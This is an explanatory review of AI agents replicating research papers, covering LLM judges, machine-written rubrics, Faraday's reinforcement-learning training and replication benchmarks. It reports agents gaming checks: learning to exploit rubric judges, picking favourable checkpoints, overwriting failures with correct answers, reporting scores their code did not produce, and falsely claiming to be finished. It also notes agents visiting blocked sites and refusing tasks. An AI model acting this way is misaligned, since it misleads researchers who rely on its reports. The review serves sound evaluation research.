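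The obvious defense is to tell the judge not to believe the agent. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their auditor to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims, and it rejected many of them, as the previous section described. They also had human graders, who did not see the auditor's scores, score all 396 runs that started. Measured against the human verdicts, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 at identifying which runs had reproduced their result. A 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML papers gave its judge a similar instruction, and the organizers rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false.

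Instructions probably aren't a complete solution. Brown and colleagues tried several simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them. The countermeasures also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake.

### Rubrics written by models

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, from the first reading of the paper to the author's approval. *AutoSOTA* (2026) notes that this is manageable for 20 papers but not for thousands, which is why its replication system builds rubrics automatically. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which introduces Faraday, also uses a model to write the rubrics for its training tasks.

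In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that the best models could summarize papers very well but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the rubrics they write can still vary from one attempt to the next. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics had about ten criteria each and nearly the same division of weight, but the criteria themselves differed enough to change the scores and the ranking of submissions. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as when the judge regraded with the same one.

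Grading a submission several times with one machine-written rubric makes the score look more precise than it is. Averaging scores over several rubrics would be better. If there is only one rubric, every agent in the comparison should at least be graded with it.

Human-written rubrics may well have the same problem. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. Each rubric takes several weeks to produce, so finding out how much the scores depend on the chosen version would take a long time.

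## Training models to replicate papers

A program that grades replications can also help train the agents that attempt them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a math problem or a program that has to pass tests. Research rarely comes with such a check. Developers have built research tasks in which agents try to improve a number, such as accuracy on a fixed dataset, but each task takes a lot of human work to build. Falck and colleagues also argue that what agents discover on such tasks tends not to carry over to other problems.

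Published papers can supply many tasks, because every results figure is a task with a known answer. The same group estimates that papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS alone could provide 36,000 tasks a year. Even when the answer is known, an agent still has to work out how to reach it by filling in missing details and deciding which experiments are worth running, which is a large part of what researchers do.

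Some earlier projects used papers to train models only in planning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extracts research goals and rubrics from papers and uses them to train models to write research plans. *PaperGym* (2026) also rewards plans that satisfy a rubric. But a plan can score well and still fail when carried out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Faraday, an agent from the company Inherent, had to run its experiments.

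### One figure in one hour

Faraday trained on Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. To build the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found results figures and their captions, and the software deleted the figures from the papers. Falck and colleagues then checked every task by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to science, in fields such as weather forecasting and protein structure.

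The agent gets the rest of the paper, the caption, internet access, 60 minutes and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. It must produce a new figure from real experiments, the code for it and a write-up. It may not look up the original paper or use code derived from it. If the original experiment is too big, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can, and it loses points for shrinking an experiment that would have fit.

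This training turned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, into Faraday. Its instructions forbid it to write code. It plans the experiments, hands the coding to Codex in small pieces, reads the results and decides what to do next. In the final version, Codex runs on GPT-5.5, which by one estimate has about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Faraday. For most of the training, Codex ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and each task lasted 30 minutes.

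### The reward

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task. It doesn't see the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. Faraday never sees the rubric. A judge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1 on five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
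- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and compute
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

One rubric is for a 2002 paper that claims extra "peephole" connections help LSTM networks learn precise timing. The connections run to three gates, which control what the network stores and outputs. On the third dimension, an agent gets 0 if it trains only networks with the connections or only networks without them. It gets 0.5 if it trains both kinds but leaves out the connections to one gate. A proper comparison gets 1, even with fewer seeds than the paper used.

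The judge is Codex running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's workspace, including the code and the full transcript, and it can rerun the code and view the original figure. The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores, so an attempt with 0 for honesty and 0.9 for everything else would still get 0.72. A faked experiment would probably lose points on other dimensions too.

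Late in training, Falck and colleagues began averaging three of the judge's scores for each attempt to reduce noise. A simpler judge that used the same prompt for every task needed eight scores per attempt to reach the same noise level.

### How GRPO uses the scores

A reward of 0.6 might be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by comparing attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt *i* is:

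Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation (std) are calculated over the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Limits on each update and a small penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes gradual.

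Faraday's training uses a "leave-one-out" baseline, which compares each attempt only with the others in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains the idea as letting each attempt serve as a baseline for all the rest. The usual formula, as given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), has no division by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

Suppose the invented classifier paper has a figure showing accuracy with and without the skipping rule, and an agent makes four attempts at it:

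| Attempt | Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Standard GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains both versions with three seeds | 0.80 | 0.47 | +0.33 | +1.39 |
| Trains both versions with one seed | 0.60 | 0.53 | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Trains only the version with the rule | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| Stops after a broken first run | 0.30 | 0.63 | −0.33 | −1.39 |

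If the four rewards were ten times closer together, the leave-one-out advantages would be ten times smaller, but the standard formula's advantages would stay the same, even though such small differences might be only judge noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which the standard formula's division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

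Both formulas give an attempt a single advantage, so a crucial decision counts the same as a routine listing of files. Falck and colleagues therefore have the judge give each turn *k* a weight uₖ as well, scaled so that:

Σₖ uₖnₖ = Σₖ nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of tokens in turn *k*, and each of them gets an advantage of uₖAᵢ. Say the best attempt above has three turns. Faraday reads the paper (1,000 tokens), decides to check the plain network before testing the rule (500 tokens), and writes up the results (500 tokens). With weights of 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, the weighted total is 500 + 1,250 + 250 = 2,000, the same as the unweighted total. Tokens in the decision turn get an advantage of 0.83 and the others get 0.17.

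In a below-average attempt, a heavy weight makes the penalty larger. The judge therefore has to pick out the turns that mattered, whether they helped or hurt.

The weights seem to have been important for keeping training stable. When the researchers removed them at a late stage, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps. They also trained the same model to do its own coding, without Codex. It scored lower than Faraday had at the same stage, even with twice as long for each task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

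### Faraday against Claude and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 (in Claude Code) and GPT-5.5 (in Codex) the same tasks, time and GPU as Faraday. Each agent made eight attempts per task. Faraday's average score beat both of theirs on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. On the science tasks, its average improvement was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

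The science result is the better guide because Faraday trained on the machine-learning tasks. At ten tasks per step, 659 training steps would have covered all 242 of those tasks about 27 times, with eight attempts at each task per pass.

The training had a large effect. Before it, the same Qwen model, with the same harness and Codex, was the weakest agent in the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using earlier attempts and the judge's feedback, but the final prompt barely raised the score and didn't close the gap. According to that prompt, agents often submitted with more than 40 minutes unused, so part of Faraday's lead may come from making better use of the hour.

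On the training tasks, Faraday led on use of resources, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure. It only matched Claude on implementation and honesty, which weakens the researchers' description of Faraday as the more rigorous scientist. Their examples do show such rigor, but were chosen from the cases with the largest margins. In one, an LSTM failed to learn a timing task. When Codex, working for Faraday, tried to set the network's weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network toward the answer with a special starting point and extra training objectives, then picked a favorable checkpoint.

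Faraday also did well with more resources. It beat Claude on five of eight new tasks that allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs, but each agent had only one attempt per task.

### What human experts thought

PhD holders and PhD students ranked attempts without knowing which agent had made them. In the study comparing Faraday with its rivals, they ranked Faraday above Claude 80% of the time, above GPT-5.5 88% of the time, and above both in 29 of 41 rankings (71%). Random ranking would put Faraday above both a third of the time.

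However, Falck and colleagues included only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The study shows that experts usually agree with the judge when the score gap is large. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

The other study tested the rubric judge on ten tasks where it disagreed with the simpler judge. It measured agreement with experts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.19 for the rubric judge and 0.15 for the simpler judge, compared with 0.30 between two experts. A tau of 0.19 means the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant. These cases were deliberately difficult, but the results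 only weakly support the claim that the judge "reliably captures human taste".

### Learning to please the judge

GPT-5.5 judges the code, but it is also Faraday's coding tool and one of the systems Faraday is compared with. If the judge favors code from its own model family, that could inflate Faraday's lead over Claude. This is less likely to explain the lead over GPT-5.5, which would get the same benefit. Any such bias can't be overwhelming, since the judge scored Claude above GPT-5.5.

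A bigger problem is that, of the three, only Faraday trained against this judge. Faraday can't read the hidden rubric, but it could still learn from more than 50,000 scored attempts what the judge scores highly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this effect in models that answer medical and science questions. The researchers trained each model with one judge and checked its progress with a panel of three stronger judges from different companies. With a weak training judge, the whole panel rejected many of the rubric items that judge credited the model with newly satisfying. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects and didn't trend upward.

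Even with a strong judge, the trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, relevant and concise than the original model's. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's.

Faraday's judge is a strong model and can rerun code, which should make it harder to fool than a judge that only reads text. Falck and colleagues also suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards gives agents less of a fixed target to exploit, though they call this an open question. But Mahmoud and colleagues also judged finished answers, and their models still learned to exploit the judge. The obvious check is to re-score the test attempts with judges from other model families, with and without the rubrics. Falck and colleagues don't report doing this, though there are only 1,632 attempts across the three agents.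 Apart from the human studies, their main safeguard is that a Claude model wrote the rubrics.

The rubrics can also be wrong or incomplete. Claude has to guess what the missing figure looks like, and for one figure in the 2002 LSTM paper it expected two curves because other figures in the paper had them. The rubric therefore gives a figure with one curve only half marks for resemblance. If the original had only one curve, a correct copy would lose points unless the judge noticed the mistake. The tasks had errors as well. The researchers corrected the captions in 17% of them, but only for the last 24 steps of training.

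Replica uses well-known papers, which were easier for people to rate, but the models had probably read many of them. Every agent did worse on newer papers, perhaps partly for this reason. Falck and colleagues removed the figures, banned looking up the originals and let the judge check for cheating. They also argue that no model has seen the process behind a figure, only the finished paper. That seems too strong, since released code records a good part of the process. Prior exposure probably doesn't explain Faraday's lead, because Claude and GPT-5.5 are likely to have seen the same papers. But it may have helped all three score higher than they would on unfamiliar papers.

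Well-known papers are also more likely to be right, so Faraday has had little practice with results that don't replicate. The researchers acknowledge this and say a larger version of Replica would need agents that report failed replications honestly and judges that recognize them.

In another test, Claude was asked to invent 20 variants of existing tasks, and Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. In half of the variants, Claude had changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite, and rewritten the paper and the target figure to match. One variant claimed that a correction step in Adam, a popular training algorithm, was unnecessary, though the real paper had found that it mattered. If the real paper is right, an experiment run honestly should contradict the variant. The scores don't show whether Faraday won by reporting the contradiction or by finding a setup that produced the result it was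 asked for.

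## How often agents succeed

The best agents of 2026 succeed on every task in one test and on only 14% of the tasks in another. The tests differ in how much of the original code the agent gets, how closely its results must match the paper's, and whether partial progress earns credit.

### PaperBench since 2025

PaperBench's first results date from April 2025. Starace and colleagues gave six models 12 hours and one GPU per paper, with three runs on each of the 20 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

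Starace and colleagues then tried a harness that removed the option to stop and told the model to take one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. The paper's headline score of 21.0% was therefore the best only in its main setup. Tripling o1's time limit to 36 hours added just 1.6 points.

They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt on each paper continued. On the three papers with complete data, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

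The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it compares the best of three people with o1's average over three runs. The participants could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Still, even the best human attempts left more than half of the weighted requirements unmet after 48 hours, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard for a few days of work.

Later PaperBench scores look very different depending on which version of the test the researchers used:

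| Year | System and model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full | 21.0% |
| 2025 | Simple agent that can't stop early, o1 | Full | 24.4% |
| 2025 | Simple agent that can't stop early, o1 | Code only | 43.4% |
| 2025 | DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code only | 73.5% |
| 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Full | 29.5% |
| 2026 | AiScientist, GLM-5 | Full | 33.7% |
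| 2026 | ReproAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code only | 73.7% |

On the full test, the best of these scores rose by about nine points in a year. The best score rose by 30 points on the code-only version, which doesn't check whether the program runs.

Chen and colleagues report 33.7% for AiScientist using GLM-5. The strongest agents may well be able to do better, since GLM-5 was not the best model available. Full evaluations are likely to be rare, partly because they are expensive. Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on all 20 papers cost $8,000, before grading.

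### Rerunning code that works

CORE-Bench tests the easier job of rerunning code that is known to work. The agent gets the code, data and README file, and has to answer questions about the output.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% (35 of 45 tasks) on the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's most difficult version. Checking the answers by hand raised the score to 95.5% (43 tasks). The benchmark's creators then announced the result in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

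*Life After Benchmark Saturation* found errors in 15 of the tasks and shortcuts in 20. The shortcuts evidently don't explain the high original scores, because scores stayed high on the corrected set of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several other agents solved 38. On another 19 tasks, mostly from physics and engineering, 12 versions of Codex scored between 84% and 100%.

Five Codex agents seemed to underestimate their own accuracy. They were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Other studies found the opposite on harder tasks, where agents overclaimed.

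The same project ran a small randomized experiment in which people reran the code for 20 papers, some with an agent's help. Those with an agent took less than half as long. The true time saving is probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished.

Agents have a harder time rerunning code that nobody has checked. Salunkhe and colleagues report 41% for papers with everything released, which is probably too low for the best current agents because the comparison left out the strongest closed models. CORE-Bench's 100% is probably too high for a typical paper with public code.

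### Rewriting deleted code

*NatureBench* (2026) groups AutoExperiment, the masked-code test mentioned earlier, with LMR-Bench, on language-modeling research, as tests of whether agents can recover reported experiments.

The newest test of this kind, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has 47 tasks from published computer-science projects and one original code-breaking challenge. For each published project, the researchers deleted the code behind the paper's main contribution and left everything it depends on. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original rather than just reproducing it.

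During those five hours, the agent can submit any number of versions. A separate judge scores each one on a set of development workloads without revealing the authors' code or their score. The agent then chooses a final version, and the judge runs it on additional workloads that the agent hasn't seen. To pass, the final version must meet the threshold for every measure on every additional workload.

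One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up AI video generation by calculating only part of the step that needs the most computation exactly and estimating the rest. To count as beating the authors' version, an agent's version has to take at least 4% less time and stay within a narrow band of the authors' results on three measures of image quality. No agent passed. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every video clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation, but its image quality fell short on two clips.

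Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks, 28 of 48 (58%). The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Each agent attempted each task only once. If the 48 tasks were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate would be about 44% to 71%.

The ranking below first place is less clear. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Gemini 4 Argon has 26 passes, or 54%, on the December leaderboard of 20 models. That conflicts with the October paper, in which only Opus 5.5 passed more than half. Gemini 4 Argon may have had a second attempt in between. Faisal also reports that the top models cost about $17 to $40 per task.

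These results show that agents can often improve on published research code, but a pass doesn't mean that the agent recovered the paper's method. In one task, a user looks up an entry in a database without the server learning which entry it was. In the paper's method, the server sends a correction value for every group of entries, although the user needs only one, because asking for that one alone would reveal the previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums from which the user can work out the right one, and this cut the size of a lookup by 27%, according to Faisal. The result is better engineering than the original, but it would not be a faithful replication of the paper.

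A passing design can also have drawbacks that its score doesn't reflect. Another task was to design a circuit that decides which data packet to send next, and the score rewarded speed but ignored size. Opus 5.5's design was the fastest, but on the largest version tested it was also the biggest of the three that passed, and it can't be scaled up as far as the paper's design.

### PaperBenchX

Most replication tests use machine-learning papers, where the software is fairly uniform. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks from 93 papers in electromagnetics, photonics (the engineering of light), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent has to use the same simulators as scientists in those fields. To reproduce an antenna result, for example, it may have to model the antenna in HFSS, a commercial simulator, choose the numerical settings and decide whether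 the calculation has settled on a stable answer.

The agent gets the paper, the simulator and a task description that specifies which experiment to reproduce and what evidence to deliver. It can see the values published in the paper but not the scoring rubric or its tolerances. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

A domain expert first built a private solution to each task and ran it within the resource limits, and two other experts reviewed the task. This took about ten hours of expert work per task. So the tasks that no agent completed should be possible, unless the reviewers missed a fault.

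Grading starts with a clean replay. Each task's score is a weighted average of its requirement scores, as in PaperBench, except that a requirement can earn partial credit. The tasks have 3,168 requirements in total, typically 38 each. A task counts as fully reproduced only if it scores above 90%.

Each requirement belongs to one of three stages. Modeling covers whether the agent set up the right physical system with the right parameters. Execution covers whether the simulation ran properly and left the necessary records. Validation covers whether the analysis of the output supports the paper's claim with numbers. The table gives average scores in percent:

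| Model | Overall | Tasks fully reproduced | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1 | 13 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 12 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
| Fable 5 | 58.0 | 11 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 | 9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| Opus 5 | 52.5 | 7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2 | 7 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 5 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 |
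| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.5 | 7 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 7 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 |
| HY3 | 27.5 | 2 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%. No model fully reproduced any of 71 tasks, and 11 of the remaining 22 were each completed by only one or two models. Choosing the right model for each task would raise the total from 13 to 22, which would help, but not enormously.

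The order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol judged every model, including itself, and a small bias towards models from the same company could account for GPT-6 Astra's 0.9-point lead. Fable 5 also refused 13 tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 11. Opus 5 took over those tasks, so each Fable score partly reflects Opus 5's work.

Every model was weakest at validation. The models often built a reasonable simulation and ran it, then failed to get results that supported the claim. In 304 of the 930 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, but only 53 of those attempts (17%) counted as full reproductions.

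The scoring explains part of this. The averages suggest that validation carries around 60% of the weight. If so, an agent with perfect scores on the other two stages would still need more than 83% on validation to pass. This weighting seems reasonable for a replication test, because a simulation that runs but gives the wrong answer hasn't reproduced the result.

On a task involving a component that passes light into a chip regardless of the light's polarization, GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Wu and colleagues trace such failures to errors in the parameters, the implementation of the physical mechanism or how the agent extracted the result. Other attempts produced no usable evidence, for instance because the submitted program loaded saved results that the evaluator couldn't regenerate.

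Models that took more turns didn't reliably score higher. Across the ten models, the correlation between turns and score was slightly negative (−0.14). Fable 5 averaged 112 turns and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, yet their scores were about a point apart. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the most turns, 373, and scored 45%.

### Why the figures differ so much

These are the best results on each test:

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Best result |
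|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected | Code that runs, and data | Correct answers about the output | 100% of tasks |
| FrontierCS 2 | Working code without the main contribution | Every measure meets its threshold | 58% of tasks |
| RECLAIM, everything released | Paper, code, data and weights | One published number, within a tolerance | 41% of papers |
| RECLAIM, no code released | Paper and public data | One published number, within a tolerance | 15% of papers |
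| PaperBenchX | Paper, task description and simulator | More than 90% of the weighted rubric | 14% of tasks |
| PaperBench, full | Paper and authors' clarifications | No threshold, so partial credit counts | 34% average score |

Agents beat the authors' code on 58% of the *FrontierCS 2* tasks but fully reproduced only 14% of the *PaperBenchX* ones. Agents get more help in *FrontierCS 2*, where the surrounding program already works, they have only a small part to write, and the judge scores every version they submit. In *PaperBenchX*, they have to build the experiment and work out for themselves whether the answer is right.

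The tests also used different models and papers, so comparing them can't show how much each feature of a test matters. Comparisons within a single test are better for that.

Measured success rates depend heavily on the threshold for success. *RECLAIM*'s auditor scores each attempt from 0 to 10, counting 8 or more as a reproduction and 6 or more as at least a partial result. Of the 33 papers with code and data but no weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced nine (27%) and got at least a partial result on 22 (67%). Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 would therefore more than double its success rate.

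An average score doesn't show how many papers an agent fully reproduced. Suppose an agent scores 85% on nine papers and 95% on a tenth. Its average is 86%, but if a full reproduction requires a score of at least 90%, it has reproduced only one paper in ten. Another agent could score 100% on five papers and 0% on the other five. Its average would be 50%, but it would be much more useful to someone who needs finished replications.

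The information agents receive seems to matter about as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the papers with everything released, 27% of those without released weights and 12% of those without released code. These are three different sets of papers, though, and papers without public code may also be harder to replicate for other reasons.

The effect of the harness can be just as large, and it depends on the model. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in CORE-Agent, the harness from the original evaluation, and 95% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it solved 100%, than in Claude Code, where it solved 92%. The best harness for a given model also depends on the task. GPT-5.4 did better in Codex than in OpenCode on CORE-Bench, but Kohler and colleagues found that it did better in OpenCode when rewriting the analyses of 48 social-science papers.

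Different harnesses also fail in different ways. CORE-Agent calculated the wrong quantity in 14 of its 26 failures. OpenCode mostly failed because it ran out of time on repeated fixes, had problems installing software, or gave up.

Scores vary by field even when the models, judge and scoring method stay the same. In *PaperBenchX*, the average score was 84% in computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. This gap could be due to difficult software, the choice of papers, or how much training data exists for each field.

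Time limits probably explain less. Extra hours barely helped o1 on PaperBench, and failed attempts in *RECLAIM* left most of their GPU budget unused. The *PaperBenchX* agents came closer to their time limit, averaging 5.6 hours per task, so longer limits might help there.

### Have the models seen the answers?

A model's training data may include a paper or its authors' code, a problem called contamination. This matters especially for replication because much of the work is recovering details that the paper omits. For the invented classifier paper, a model that had memorized the authors' repository could reproduce their method of ranking the training examples without running experiments to find it. Its success would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a new paper.

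PaperBench is increasingly exposed to this problem. Its papers are from 2024, and the authors' code is online for almost all of them. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but warned that later models could be affected. Some of the improvement since then could therefore come from memory, and the scores alone don't show how much.

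Agents can also look up the answer during the test. PaperBench allows them to browse the internet but blocks certain sites for each paper, including the authors' repository and any known replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for blocked addresses and reviewed the matches by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) and scored those runs zero. This check catches visits to listed sites, but it can't detect whether an agent used a copy on an unlisted site or reproduced code the model memorized in training.

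Using papers newer than a model's training data reduces the risk that the model memorized their code. *RECLAIM* uses papers from NeurIPS 2025, and its creators can rebuild it each year with papers from new conferences. Some of its agents use 2026 models, which may have seen the 2025 papers in training. The risk is lowest for the 33 papers without released code, because there was no official program to memorize. Agents did worst on these papers, but the missing code also makes the task harder, so the lower scores aren't evidence that memorization inflated the others.

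The drop on newer papers in the Faraday study is also hard to interpret, because newer papers could simply involve more complicated experiments.

Another approach is to keep the tasks private. *PaperBenchX* has published 12 of its 93 tasks and holds back the rest, along with the experts' solutions. *FrontierCS 2* keeps more than 100 further tasks private. Private solutions can't leak into training data, but the papers behind them are public, and so is any code their authors released.

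*FrontierCS 2* also guards against memorization through its pass rule. On the SVG-EAR task, an agent must be 4% faster than the authors' code, so recalling the deleted code perfectly would not be enough to pass. Memory could still give the agent a very good starting point.

Researchers could measure the effect of contamination directly by giving one model two sets of papers, one published before its training data ends and one after. The sets would need to match in field, difficulty and required computing power, and the agent could not have access to the papers' original code. A much lower success rate on the newer set would then be hard to explain without contamination.

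## Code that runs but does not do what the paper says

Silent errors are harder for an agent to notice than crashes, because the program runs to the end and the output looks plausible even though the code departs from the method in the paper. Some of these departures change the result a great deal and others barely change it, so the result is a poor guide to whether the code is right.

### Where silent errors come from

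Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, list eight kinds of mismatch between a research document and its code, from missing modules to results typed directly into a script. They make no assumption about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. That seems sensible, because the same line of code can come from carelessness or from an attempt to make the work look finished. It's usually easier to tell where in the work an error arose than whether it was deliberate, and where it arose also determines the symptoms.

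Some errors start with a misread equation. *SciCoQA* gives the example of a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and then adds another. The code first passes both numbers through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can't amplify its input or subtract from it. The network still trains, but with a restriction that appears nowhere in the paper. Printing the range of the two numbers would reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a related mistake in a test by Hu and colleagues. It wrote code for the separate parts of an equation with a random term but never combined them, and its evaluation code used a simpler equation without the randomness. Searching the code for the paper's symbols would not have revealed the mistake, because the symbols were there.

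An agent may also replace the paper's method with an easier one. SAM 2, a model that picks out objects in images and video, uses an image network called Hiera, which processes the image in four stages of increasing width (96, 192, 384 and 768). Hu and colleagues found that an agent had instead used a standard vision transformer with twelve identical blocks of width 768. The same program was supposed to use a special attention mechanism to compare each new frame with stored features from earlier frames, but it joined the old features to the new ones and ran ordinary attention over everything. The sign of substitution in both cases is a familiar textbook design where the paper describes an unusual one.

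Unlike most bugs, leaked test data makes results look too good. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a case from a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. One agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into its own experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

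A program can also measure the wrong thing or interpret a correct measurement backwards. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited a paper by an agent called DeepScientist on a problem where the aim was to minimize cost. The paper treated higher numbers as better, so a baseline with a cost of 1,035.1 looked like the best result when it was the worst. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which the code tested a statistical model on simulated data instead of the real data and produced an ordinary-looking but meaningless score. A sign of this error is that changing the real data does not change the score.

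Shrinking an experiment is legitimate if the agent reports it. In a pilot for their test, Hu and colleagues had an agent replicate a paper that measures how toxic a language model's output is on 1,199 prompts. The agent's code processed only 295. The average toxicity might come out about right, but its margin of error would be twice as wide. In another case, an agent trained on 10,000 game levels where the paper used 900,000. The easiest way to spot this is to check a count, such as the number of rows in the output file.

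Finally, an agent may invent a result or copy it from somewhere else. In the 936-agent study, one script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. This kind of problem shows up as a final table that omits failures recorded in the raw output. An agent may also copy a real measurement from a different program. Meng and colleagues found a paper by AI Scientist-v2, another research agent, that reported a score of 25.39, although the submitted code had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment with a changed version of the method. In the tests on biological tools described in the next section, an agent submitted a lookup table as its model.

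### How common they are

*SA-Bench*, the test by Hu and colleagues, has the most detailed measurements of how closely code from paper-to-code agents matches the paper. Agreement averaged 0.221 out of 1 across all 12 combinations of model and harness. Agents did best on numerical settings (0.290), followed by equations and algorithms (0.244), the order of steps (0.190) and the experimental protocol, such as datasets and baselines (0.160). This order held for most combinations, but the three with the lowest overall scores did worse on numerical settings than on equations and algorithms. Implementing a baseline is harder than copying a learning rate into one line of code because it involves many decisions that all have to be right.

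The judge gave a score of zero to 7,034 of 17,892 claims. In 40.8% of these cases, it found code that used the right names but did not do what the paper describes. Another 16.2% were stubs, placeholders that the agent never filled in. Stubs are easy to find by reading the code, but a quick reader will accept a function with the right name and the wrong contents, which makes it much more dangerous.

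These averages probably make agents look worse than they are. The judge had instructions to prefer lower scores, and for each claim it received only the two most relevant excerpts from a search. Hu and colleagues checked 200 scores by hand against the evidence the search had collected and agreed with about 87% of them, but this wouldn't reveal code the search had missed. The agents also had only 45 minutes per paper and no access to outside repositories, which must have made the protocol claims harder. The order of difficulty is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

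*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks from published biology studies, and runs their code instead of just reading it. For each task, an agent gets the raw data, the research objective and guidance on which methods to use. It must produce 138 result files across all the tasks, and a program compares each file with the published one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 48% of the files on each task close enough to preserve the main biological meaning.

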